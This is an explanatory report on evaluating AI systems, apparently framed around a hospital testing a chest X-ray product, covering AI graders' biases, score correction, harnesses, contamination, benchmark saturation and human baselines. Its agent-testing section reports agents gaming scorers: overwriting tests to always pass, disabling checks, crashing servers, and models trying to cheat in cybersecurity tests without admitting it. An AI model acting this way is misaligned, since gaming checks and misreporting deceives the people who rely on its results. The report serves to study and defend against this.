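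### How well AI graders agree with experts

Having physicians mark thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use an AI grader, a language model that is given the question, the answer and usually a rubric, and returns a verdict. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge".

Hisada and colleagues tested nine graders (five models, some with different reasoning settings) against 997 verdicts that physicians had given and then settled in a review. The graders' F1 scores ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, compared with 0.756 between two individual physicians. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the graders were compared with the settled verdicts and each physician with a colleague's verdicts from before the review. Two physicians who each matched the settled verdict 86% of the time, and made unrelated mistakes, would agree with each other only 76% of the time (0.86²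 + 0.14²). Physicians could therefore be as good as the best grader.

Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model run with reasoning off, was the best grader, and GPT-6.1-Sol ranked last. A model's general ability is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will apply a particular rubric.

Good average agreement can also hide a grader's failures on individual criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five AI graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling the graders helped little. The paper recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews evidence that graders often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. A hospital that asks for an accuracy score might therefore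 get one that partly reflects how well the answer is written.

AI graders don't always give the same answer the same verdict. When Hisada and colleagues had a grader mark the same answers again using identically worded criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed.

### Length, position and the grader's own answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described two biases in LLM graders that researchers have studied since. Graders tend to prefer longer answers, even when those are no better, and when comparing two answers they tend to favor one position, usually the first.

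Later models are less susceptible to bias when grading. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested graders for twelve biases and reported an overall bias rate of 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, against 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12.3% for o4-mini. However, o4-mini's rate for length bias was still 30.5%.

A longer answer may be better, so evaluators can't simply deduct points for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for length made a grader worse at identifying the best summaries (0.43, down from 0.52) in a collection of news summaries where human ratings rose with length. Warning the grader about length bias may be safer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a grader that criticised its first verdict for favouring length and then judged again improved its accuracy from 0.764 to 0.916 on items designed to expose that bias.

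Position bias is easy to detect by showing a grader each pair of answers in both orders. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of older open models as graders (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and collecting 9,312 verdicts. In 55.4% of pairs, the winner changed with the order. A grader that tossed a coin each time would change its verdict in half the pairs, so a rate above 50% means that the order was deciding many of them. The usual remedy is to count such pairs as ties, which removes the bias but also discards any information in the grader's verdicts on more than half of these pairs.

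#### Do graders favour their own answers?

A grader that rates its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may be good. To account for answer quality, Awuni and colleagues compared how much different graders supported the same family's answers. Qwen and Yi each got 7.6 percentage points more support from their own family's grader than from the others, and the average over the four families was 6.7 points. Comparing one grader's support for different families' answers was misleading, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. By that measure, the Qwen grader supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, while the Yi grader showed no such preference for Yi's.

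Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the same principle to newer models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that physicians had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown without names and in random order. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the average rank from the other seven. All eight models did this, with or without a rubric, and showing them who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

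Some researchers think that much apparent self-preference is just poor grading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared graders with others of similar ability and found that the measured preference fell by almost 99% on average on a set of mathematics problems. But on MMLU, seven of the eleven models still showed a significant preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports an apparent preference that disappeared when controls were added.

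Random mistakes can't fully account for what Ansari and colleagues observed. A grader that ranked at random would, on average, put every answer in the middle. This would raise the ranking of a weak model's own answers and lower that of a strong model's, but in the study all eight models' answers rose. The cause may still not be a preference for a familiar style, since a model that has learned a wrong dose will recommend that dose and then mark it as correct. But Awuni and colleagues found that graders assigned about twice the probability per word to text from their own model family as to other text, and that this familiarity was associated with more than half of the preference.

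For someone comparing products, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of graders changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel that represented every model family equally. An evaluator should therefore choose graders from several families, preferably excluding those that produced the answers, and name the graders in the results.

### Correcting a grader's pass rate

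A high rate of agreement with experts is not enough to justify using an AI grader, though evaluators usually rely on it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a grader that agrees with experts on 90% of answers can still put a system's score 10 points too high or too low, depending on whether it wrongly passes or wrongly fails answers. In the worst case, it could score one system 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, while leading models often differ by only a few points.

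The hospital needs the two error rates separately. In a hypothetical example, an AI grader passes 700 of 1,000 reports written by the report-writing product. Radiologists check a random 300 of the 1,000 without seeing the grader's verdicts, and judge 200 right and 100 wrong. The grader passed 190 of the 200 right reports, a sensitivity of 95%, and failed 80 of the 100 wrong ones, a specificity of 80%. The formula that corrects a score for wrong reference answers can also be used here to estimate the true share of right reports, which is (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) ≈ 67%, where 0.20 is the grader's chance of passing a wrong report.

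*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on how good the system is. On average, this grader would score a system correctly if its true score were 80%. It scores weaker systems too high, because they give more wrong answers that it can pass by mistake, and stronger ones too low. A system with a true score of 60% would get 65%, and one with a true score of 90% would get 87.5%, so the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 22.5.

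The corrected figure is uncertain because the hospital has only estimated the two error rates, and a poor grader magnifies that uncertainty. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.75 here. If a grader is hardly better than chance, J is close to zero, and a small error in either estimated rate can change the corrected figure greatly.

Lee and colleagues show that a grader's error rates can be measured once and reused for every product, even if the mix of right and wrong answers changes, as long as the grader is equally good at judging each product's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which the grader was not equally good. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the true accuracy of the model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points higher than that of Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader,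 Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and weakening the conclusion if the values are low or far apart.

### How much human checking a grader saves

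The radiologists' 300 reports would have given the hospital an estimate of 67% without any AI grader, since they judged 200 of them right. The grader can make that estimate more precise. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two sources in a simple way:

estimate = grader's pass rate on the unchecked reports + average of (human verdict − grader's verdict) on the checked reports

The grader passed 490 of the 700 unchecked reports, or 70%. On the 300 checked reports, it passed 210 and the radiologists passed 200, so it overstated the pass rate by 3.3 points. The corrected estimate is 70 − 3.3, or about 67%. The method works even if the grader is poor, because the checked reports show its average error, but they must be a random sample of the same product's reports. A refined version gives the grader less weight when its verdicts are only loosely related to the human ones. In Fiedler's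 biology example, that version correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8.

Dorner and colleagues worked out how much human checking any method of this kind can save. Even with an unlimited supply of AI verdicts, the human-checked sample becomes worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times its actual size, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. For the grader in the example, ρ² is about 0.60, so 300 checked reports could be worth as much as about 740.

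The saving shrinks as the system improves. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the grader agrees with the truth no more often than the system is right, the factor cannot exceed 2. If a system is right 90% of the time and a grader correctly judges 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, then among 1,000 answers the grader would fail 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones. These are the same numbers as in the X-ray table, and half the alarms are again false. The factor is about 1.6, so the 300 checked reports would be worth at most about 490. In experiments with real models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models graded a much weaker one.

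Without human checks, a weak grader can reverse a ranking. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions where a weaker model's answers serve as the answer key, and several better models correctly answer every question the weaker model does, plus others. Each of those additional correct answers counts as a mistake, so the best model ranks last.

The limit of 2 need not apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it. The hospital can make grading easier by giving the grader the findings that the three radiologists agreed on for each film. The grader then only has to decide whether two short texts describe the same thing, and doesn't need to know how to read an X-ray.

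## Running the test

The hospital now has its films, reference answers and scoring rules. Two teams could still test the same product on those films and get different scores, because each must also choose a *protocol*: the wording of the request, the format of the answer, the tools and computing budget, the number of attempts, and the software around the model.

### How far the protocol can move a score

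ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, describes running one model on the same games through two *harnesses*. A harness is the software that feeds a model its inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

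| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers, moved the score by 45 points in the standard harness and by about 3 in the other. An evaluator can't measure the effect of one setting and assume it stays the same when another setting changes. The better score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

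OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra support this explanation.

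More attempts also raise a score. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in a mathematics test in each of two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, but they were not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run solved it gives eight, or 17% instead of 13%. Evaluators call this measure *pass@k*, where k is the number of attempts. If a system has a chance p of success at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

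pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A system that succeeds 20% of the time would have a pass@5 of 67%. That figure is useful when something such as a proof checker can easily pick out the right attempt. The hospital has no such checker for X-rays, so it needs the score for a single attempt.

Extra computing can be expensive for what it adds. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave several systems ten problems and 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much. A lead of two problems out of ten is weak evidence that the harness is better.

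Wording and format matter most for the version of the hospital's product that writes reports. "Describe this film" might produce fewer mentions of faint patches than "List every finding, including doubtful ones". The scoring program can also require a format that the prompt doesn't mention. Zhu and colleagues describe a mathematics benchmark whose scoring relies on the answer starting with "Answer:". Epoch AI avoids this problem on its FrontierMath benchmark by stating the requirements in the prompt, including the 30-second limit on running the submitted code.

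### Elicitation

*Elicitation* means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a system can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes it as a series of experiments in which the evaluator changes a setting, looks at the results and tries again. Without elicitation, a test may miss some of the system's abilities.

Too much tuning on the test items causes the opposite error. Suppose the hospital tries 20 wordings on the same 100 films, and every wording is really 80% accurate. Chance alone will make some look better than others. If their mistakes were unrelated, the best would score about 87% on average, and the hospital would report a 7-point improvement that doesn't exist. In practice the wordings would fail on many of the same films, which would shrink the false gain but not eliminate it.

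The Network calls tuning on the items used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into separate sets, with two to five items for informal exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. These shares are a rule of thumb and would suit the hospital badly, because a fifth of its 1,000 films would include only about 20 showing pneumonia. The hospital would do better to tune on other films from its archive and keep all 1,000 for the final score.

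### Identical settings or the best settings for each system

The Network advises evaluators to always score systems the same way, but to use the purpose of the test to decide whether the systems should also get the same prompts and settings.

Running systems under identical settings shows how they compare under those settings. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness for this reason, and because it thinks a future system with human-like general ability should be able to solve the games with the little help this harness gives. But identical settings can still disadvantage some systems. For example, a harness that deletes private reasoning handicaps a model trained to reuse that reasoning.

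Testing each system at its best settings supports claims about what it can do. This is especially important when the claim is that a system *cannot* do something, such as break into a computer network, because a failure with poor settings is little evidence that it can't. The evaluator also has to report whether the system's safeguards were on, since a refusal can look like a lack of skill. Comparisons at best settings are fair only if each system is tuned with similar effort. If one supplier's engineers spend a month tuning their product and the hospital spends an afternoon on its rival, the difference in scores will partly reflect the extra tuning.

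OpenAI recommends a third option, which is to test with the settings that its own products use. This is usually right for a buyer. The hospital wants to know how the product will perform as installed, so it should test the version, cut-off and prompts that its staff will use. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels each one.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which can include benchmark questions. A developer can also train on a benchmark deliberately to climb a ranking. The hospital's films aren't on the web, but the supplier may have bought older films from the same archive. The hospital should ask the supplier whether it did, and preferably test on films taken after the product's training ended.

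Most detection methods look for signs that a model has memorized test items. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so an unusually high probability for a test item suggests contamination. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten such methods by deliberately contaminating models. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on half of the questions from six benchmarks, along with worked solutions from a stronger model. It scored 47.2% on average, compared with 38.4% after similar training without the benchmark questions.

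At first, some methods could detect this. The best method rated a question the model had been trained on as more suspicious than a new one 89% of the time, but it needs information about the training data that outsiders rarely have. Several simpler methods did so about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then briefly trained the model on only uncontaminated questions using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and gets rewards for correct answers. This made the contamination harder to detect, but it still raised the score. The contaminated model scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through both stages without benchmark questions. In another experiment, the researchers contaminated advanced reasoning models at the very end of training. Almost every detection method then did little better than guessing, because the models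 had also become more confident about similar questions they had never seen. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a model is uncontaminated just because these methods find nothing.

Testers can also compare a model's scores on items its developer has seen with its scores on items the developer hasn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in its hardest part, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back, the reverse of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had all 290 problems but only 237 of the solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. Epoch does not call either gap statistically significant, and so few problems or solutions were held back that the comparisons could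 have detected only a large effect.

### Private, newly written and blind test sets

Since detection is unreliable, evaluators try to prevent contamination. Each way of doing so has a cost.

| Test set | How it protects the test | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private: the evaluator keeps the items secret | Developers can't find the items on the web | Outsiders can't check the items, and a developer whose servers run the model may receive them |
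| Newly written: the items are more recent than the training data | The system can't have trained on them | Writing them is expensive, and after publication they are no longer new |
| Blind: the developer submits its model to whoever holds the items | The developer never receives the items | Outsiders can't check the items, and the developer must let someone else run its model |

Keeping test items private makes faulty ones harder to find. Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath private, and expert mathematicians had vetted the problems. Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers.

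Testers can be more open when they use new items. First Proof ran its systems in early October 2026 and published the problems, solutions, referee reports, costs and logs on October 14. Anyone can now check the grading, but the next round will need new problems. OpenAI built a cybersecurity test for *GPT-6 Astra* from software flaws dating from June to August 2026, because older ones might have been in the model's training data. A lower score on new items doesn't by itself prove contamination, since the new items may be harder.

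NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, uses blind data. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participants. Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs on the data in a closed environment. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which ask a model to interpret images:

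- 641 trials on quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons
- 10,000 trials on variants in the human genome
- 3,000 trials on recognising public safety events

NIST plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty, but AITE started with results from only one example model. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Blind data rules out prior exposure to the test data as the reason for a high score, but a model that performs well on genome images may still perform badly on X-rays.

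### Tests of agents

An agent's test includes an environment, such as a website or a set of files, and a program that checks what the agent did there, and both can fail. Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers *task validity*, which means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability in question, and *outcome validity*, which means that the scoring program passes an agent only if it has completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

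OSWorld tests whether agents can use a computer, partly on live websites. Changes to those sites after its release broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks and lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 percentage points.

Agents could pass other tasks without doing them. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's own machine. Without knowing the password, an agent could replace the tests with ones that always pass and score 100%. CVE-Bench, which tests agents' ability to attack websites, counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the command had not run. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5 points.

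Agents do exploit such gaps. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the records of past tests at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They distinguish *solution contamination*, where an agent finds the answer during the test, from *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended. Agents had looked up walkthroughs of hacking challenges online and switched off checks in code they were supposed to fix. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, they crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Agents succeeded this way in at least 4.8% of the logs. The other rates were between 0.1% and 0.3%.

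Attempts to cheat may be much more common than successes. CyberScoop reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute tested for cheating tried it in cybersecurity tests, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

The hospital would face the same problem if it tested an agent that could search its archive for a patient's earlier films. The archive also contains the radiologist's original report, which the agent could copy. The hospital should block access to the report and state in the prompt that the agent may not use it, because what counts as cheating varies between tests. For example, Epoch AI lets models search for mathematics papers during FrontierMath.

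Someone also has to read the logs of what agents did. If agents cheated in 3 of 1,000 logs, a random check of 50 would have only about a 14% chance of including one of those cases. CAISI therefore recommends using AI tools to search all of the logs. People should check a sample of the tools' verdicts, as with any other AI grader.

### Saturation and when to retire a test

Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the original 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, each of which condenses weeks of research into a question that a program can mark. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% at the launch in July 2025 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI, which had once suggested that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades,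 declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from slightly different tests, because the June update corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. But those 19 problems made up only 38% of the original test, so even if no system could have passed any of them, the changes can't explain most of the 93-point rise.

After the update, 41 private problems remained, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of them. Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.2%, or 37. A gap of three problems could easily be due to chance, and a better model could solve only one more.

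Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define *saturation* by these two signs together: the scores of the best models are statistically indistinguishable, and they are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the best models are indistinguishable at a low score, the benchmark has *stagnated*, and better models may separate again. To measure how closely the top five models are bunched, they calculate

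S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The standard error is the typical size of a chance difference between two scores. S is close to 1 when the gap between scores is small compared with this error and close to 0 when it is large. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks studied were saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Keeping the test data private gave no clear protection against saturation, though only four of the 60 were private. If models are really improving, even private benchmarks would be expected to saturate.

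The figure of nearly half depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of items with its square root to stop huge benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best of five X-ray products scores 97% on the hospital's films and the fifth scores 95.5%. With all 1,000 films counted, S is about 0.04, which they class as low saturation. With the square root, the test counts as only 32 films and S is about 0.91, which they class as very high. When they checked the effect of using the full number, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore better for finding the most saturated benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

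An evaluator should stop using a test to rank the best systems once the differences between them are no larger than chance or errors in the answer key could produce. The test may still be useful for checking cheaper systems or making sure an update hasn't broken anything. If all the products reach 97%, the hospital could compare them on a new set of faint and badly positioned films.

FrontierMath's organisers have moved to problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open problems and $300 of computing for each. A model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, so nobody needs to know the answer beforehand. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other models solved none.

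### What to log

Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problems and budget in advance because people often announce AI's successes in mathematics without disclosing the failures, the cost or the human help. An ordinary test can mislead in the same way if the evaluator keeps only the best run. For another team to repeat the hospital's test, the log needs at least the following:

| What to log | Why another team needs it |
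|---|---|
| Exact version of the product and model, the company running it, and the dates | Suppliers update products, and the same model can behave differently on another company's servers |
| Full prompts, cut-off, reasoning effort, tools, memory settings and safeguards | Any of them can change the score |
| Limits on time, computing and attempts, and the actual cost | A larger budget can turn failures into successes |
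| Version of the films and reference answers | Corrections to either change the score |
| Version of the test and scoring code, plus any AI grader, its instructions and its verdicts | The same answer can pass under one scorer and fail under another |
| Every input, output and action, including errors, refusals and timeouts | The total score doesn't show cheating or technical faults |
| Purpose of each run (trial, tuning or final) and every setting tried | Readers can see whether the final score came from a fair run or the luckiest of many |

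The Network recommends starting with a small run to check that the software works and the log is complete. If the model scores far below the developer's published figure in this run, it may be running in a degraded form, for example because a company has rounded its parameters to save memory.

Even a complete log won't guarantee that a repeat test gives identical answers. A language model's *temperature* setting controls the randomness of its wording, but even at zero, outputs may vary with how the provider groups requests for processing. The hospital should therefore run each film several times and log every answer, so that another team can tell ordinary fluctuation from a real change in the product.

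## Setting up a comparison with people

If the product flags 90 of the 100 pneumonias, the hospital will want to know how many its own staff would have found. The number will vary with who reads the films, how long they have and what they know about each patient. The right conditions for the comparison depend on what the hospital wants to learn, so it has to decide that first.

| Question | People to compare with | Conditions |
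|---|---|---|
| Can the product take over a job? | Those who do the job now | Their normal working day, with the usual tools and patient notes |
| Does it help people do the job? | Similar people, some with the product and some without | The same films and time limits for everyone |
| Does it recognise pneumonia the way people do? | People whose relevant knowledge is close to the product's | The same information for both, without obstacles unrelated to the ability |

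To find out whether the product helps its radiologists, the hospital needs an uplift study, which compares people working with AI to people working without it. The hospital can't tell this from a score for the product alone, because radiologists may ignore correct flags or trust wrong ones.

To find out whether the product can take over a job, the hospital should compare it with the people who do that job now. Suppose that emergency doctors look at each night's films themselves and phone a radiologist when something worries them. The product would take over that decision, so the emergency doctors are the right comparison. Radiologists would probably find more pneumonias, but the hospital doesn't have enough of them to read every film the same day. It needs to include them only to check the supplier's claim that the product is as good as a radiologist.

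### Choosing the people

The hospital needs a comparison group of doctors with the same mix of experience as those on duty on an ordinary night, rather than the representative adults that Google DeepMind proposes in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. A group of three professors of chest radiology would set a standard that few night shifts could meet.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) gives three principles for comparing people with machines. Researchers should design the test around the differences between human and machine thinking, give both sides matching trials, and follow normal practice for psychology experiments, including a pilot, a random order of trials and fair pay. They should also keep members of the research team out of the human group, because they have fixed ideas about how to do the task.

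The hospital has a similar reason to exclude the three radiologists who set the reference answers. Suppose every radiologist is right on 90% of films and their mistakes are unrelated. A member of the panel agrees with its majority on 91% of films, because the member's own vote helps decide the majority. An equally accurate radiologist from outside the panel agrees on only about 88%.

The group also has to be large enough to show how much people differ. Cowley and colleagues cite a claim, based on a single human annotator, that a program had surpassed people at classifying images. With only one person, nobody can tell whether the score is typical. In their own experiment, they collected answers from 50 people for every trial. The hospital can't hire 50 radiologists, but eight reading 250 films each would give two readings of every film and some idea of how much radiologists differ.

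How participants join a study also affects the human baseline. The baseline in *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) came from 20 unpaid volunteers aged 18 to 34 who were curious about AI and wanted to test themselves. The paper rightly does not present their result as an estimate for the population.

### Time, tools, instructions and pay

People can do badly on a test because of the equipment. V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, has a published human accuracy of 98.95%. When Kang and colleagues tested people on 96 of its items, accuracy was only 60.6%, even though they read the question first, had unlimited time and chose between two answers. The pictures were at most 6.7 inches wide, so some details may have been too small to see. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in on such pictures, or labelling the human score as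 limited by the display. Of the 101 benchmark reports they checked, only one gave the screen resolution and only one gave a time limit.

The hospital should therefore let its readers use the monitors and zoom they have at work. Whether to show them patient notes is a harder choice, because the product receives only the image, while a doctor usually also knows some of the patient's history, such as a three-day fever. Withholding the notes makes the comparison a fair test of image reading but an unrealistic test of the job. The hospital can test both by asking each reader for an answer from the image alone, then showing the notes and asking again.

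Fatigue is a similar case because it may affect a doctor who has read 200 films but won't affect the product. If the hospital is deciding whether to hand over night work to the product, it should measure the effect of tiredness by having the readers work a normal shift. If it wants to know whether people and the product respond to the same signs, it should use short sessions with breaks.

Both sides also need the same definition of pneumonia and the same advice about doubtful cases. If the supplier set the cut-off on the assumption that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the readers should be told that figure. They should not be told that a tenth of the films show pneumonia, because they could then expect to find a certain number of cases. A few practice films with answers would keep them from losing marks because the form is unfamiliar.

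Pay can change how people work. Paying people by the film rewards speed, while paying them by the hour gives them no particular reason to look at a film again. Cowley and colleagues paid by the task, but used a pilot to set a rate that would earn participants roughly $15 an hour. They also made 10% of the trials attention checks or questions with an obvious answer, to detect people who were clicking through without paying attention.

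### The same items and the same scoring

The product and the readers should see the same films, because even two random samples from the archive could differ in difficulty. They should also answer in the same format. Kang and colleagues found that human accuracy was 16 to 21 percentage points lower when questions had their original two to five answer options than when every question had two.

People also have a cut-off, although nobody can observe it directly. Suppose a typical reader misses 15 of the 100 pneumonias and raises 36 false alarms, while the product misses 10 and raises 90 false alarms. If a miss counts as 5 false alarms, the reader does better, with a total equivalent to 111 false alarms against the product's 140. If a miss counts as 20, the product does better, with 290 against the reader's 336. The hospital has to choose how to weight the errors to say which is better, and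 it should do so before it sees the results.

For the version of the product that writes reports, the graders shouldn't know which reports came from people. Radiologists often dictate in fragments, so a typist could put all the reports into one layout before grading, without changing the findings.

Cowley and colleagues tried out their framework on *one-shot learning*, learning a new category from a single example. Participants saw five examples each of five kinds of object and one example of a sixth, then sorted new objects into the six kinds. The objects had letters instead of names and were computer-generated shapes, so nobody could draw on experience with them. Blurred reminder pictures reduced the demands on memory. The table shows the accuracy of 134 people and of a simple image-recognition program.

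| | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials, five examples | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy trials, one example | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard trials, five examples | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard trials, one example | 70.4% | 36.7% |

On hard trials, the program beat people when it had five examples but did much worse than them when it had one. A single average would have hidden this difference. Cowley and colleagues attribute the drop to how this program handled categories with unequal numbers of examples, so the results don't show a limit on machines in general. The people may also have had some unintended help, because they could have compared each new object directly with the blurred reminders.

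### Performance and competence

The design of that experiment reflects a distinction from linguistics, which Firestone applied to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). *Competence* is what a person or system knows, and *performance* is what they do when someone tests them. For example, when psychologists show babies an object floating without support, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface. Babies seem to know that things fall, but they still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, which hides that knowledge.

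A *species-fair* comparison equalises such obstacles, or works around them, before anyone draws conclusions about competence. One way to do this is to give the machine a human limitation. Changes too small for people to notice can make a program label a picture of a cat as a dog. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would fool programs viewing the picture through a model of the human retina. These changes also made the cat look more like a dog to people, at least at a glance.

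Researchers can also test people under the same limitation as a machine. Some programs label meaningless patterns as familiar things, such as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list with no "none of these" option. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people picked the program's label more often than chance would predict.

A fair comparison between people and programs sometimes needs different test items for each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly once the patch shrinks past a certain point. Programs seemed to get worse gradually, but researchers had selected those patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing the program instead, its accuracy also dropped suddenly.

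Removing obstacles can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone draws a parallel with an older kind of image-recognition network. On one problem about whether two shapes were the same, people needed six examples, while the best of these networks still performed close to chance after a million. The pictures were simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so no superficial obstacle seemed to explain the failure.

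A buyer can reasonably object that hidden competence doesn't help a patient whose pneumonia the product missed. The hospital is buying performance under its own conditions and should count every miss, whatever the cause. Firestone doesn't dispute this, and treats the comparison of minds as separate from the engineering goal of building such machines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also says that tests of cognitive ability can't replace tests of the work a system will do.

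The distinction still helps a buyer decide what to do about a failure. Suppose the product misses 10 pneumonias, 6 of them on films the archive had compressed. If it finds those 6 on the original files, the hospital can change the archive's settings. If it doesn't, the hospital needs a better product. Until someone changes the settings, the number of misses is 10 either way.

### Is the human standard realistic?

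People who compare a machine with "a human" often imagine a well-rested expert who never makes a silly mistake. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, uses the term *anthropofabulation* for scoring a machine or an animal against an inflated picture of human ability. Psychologists have made the same mistake with apes, for example by testing children on a parent's lap but chimpanzees through a plastic screen, with strangers.

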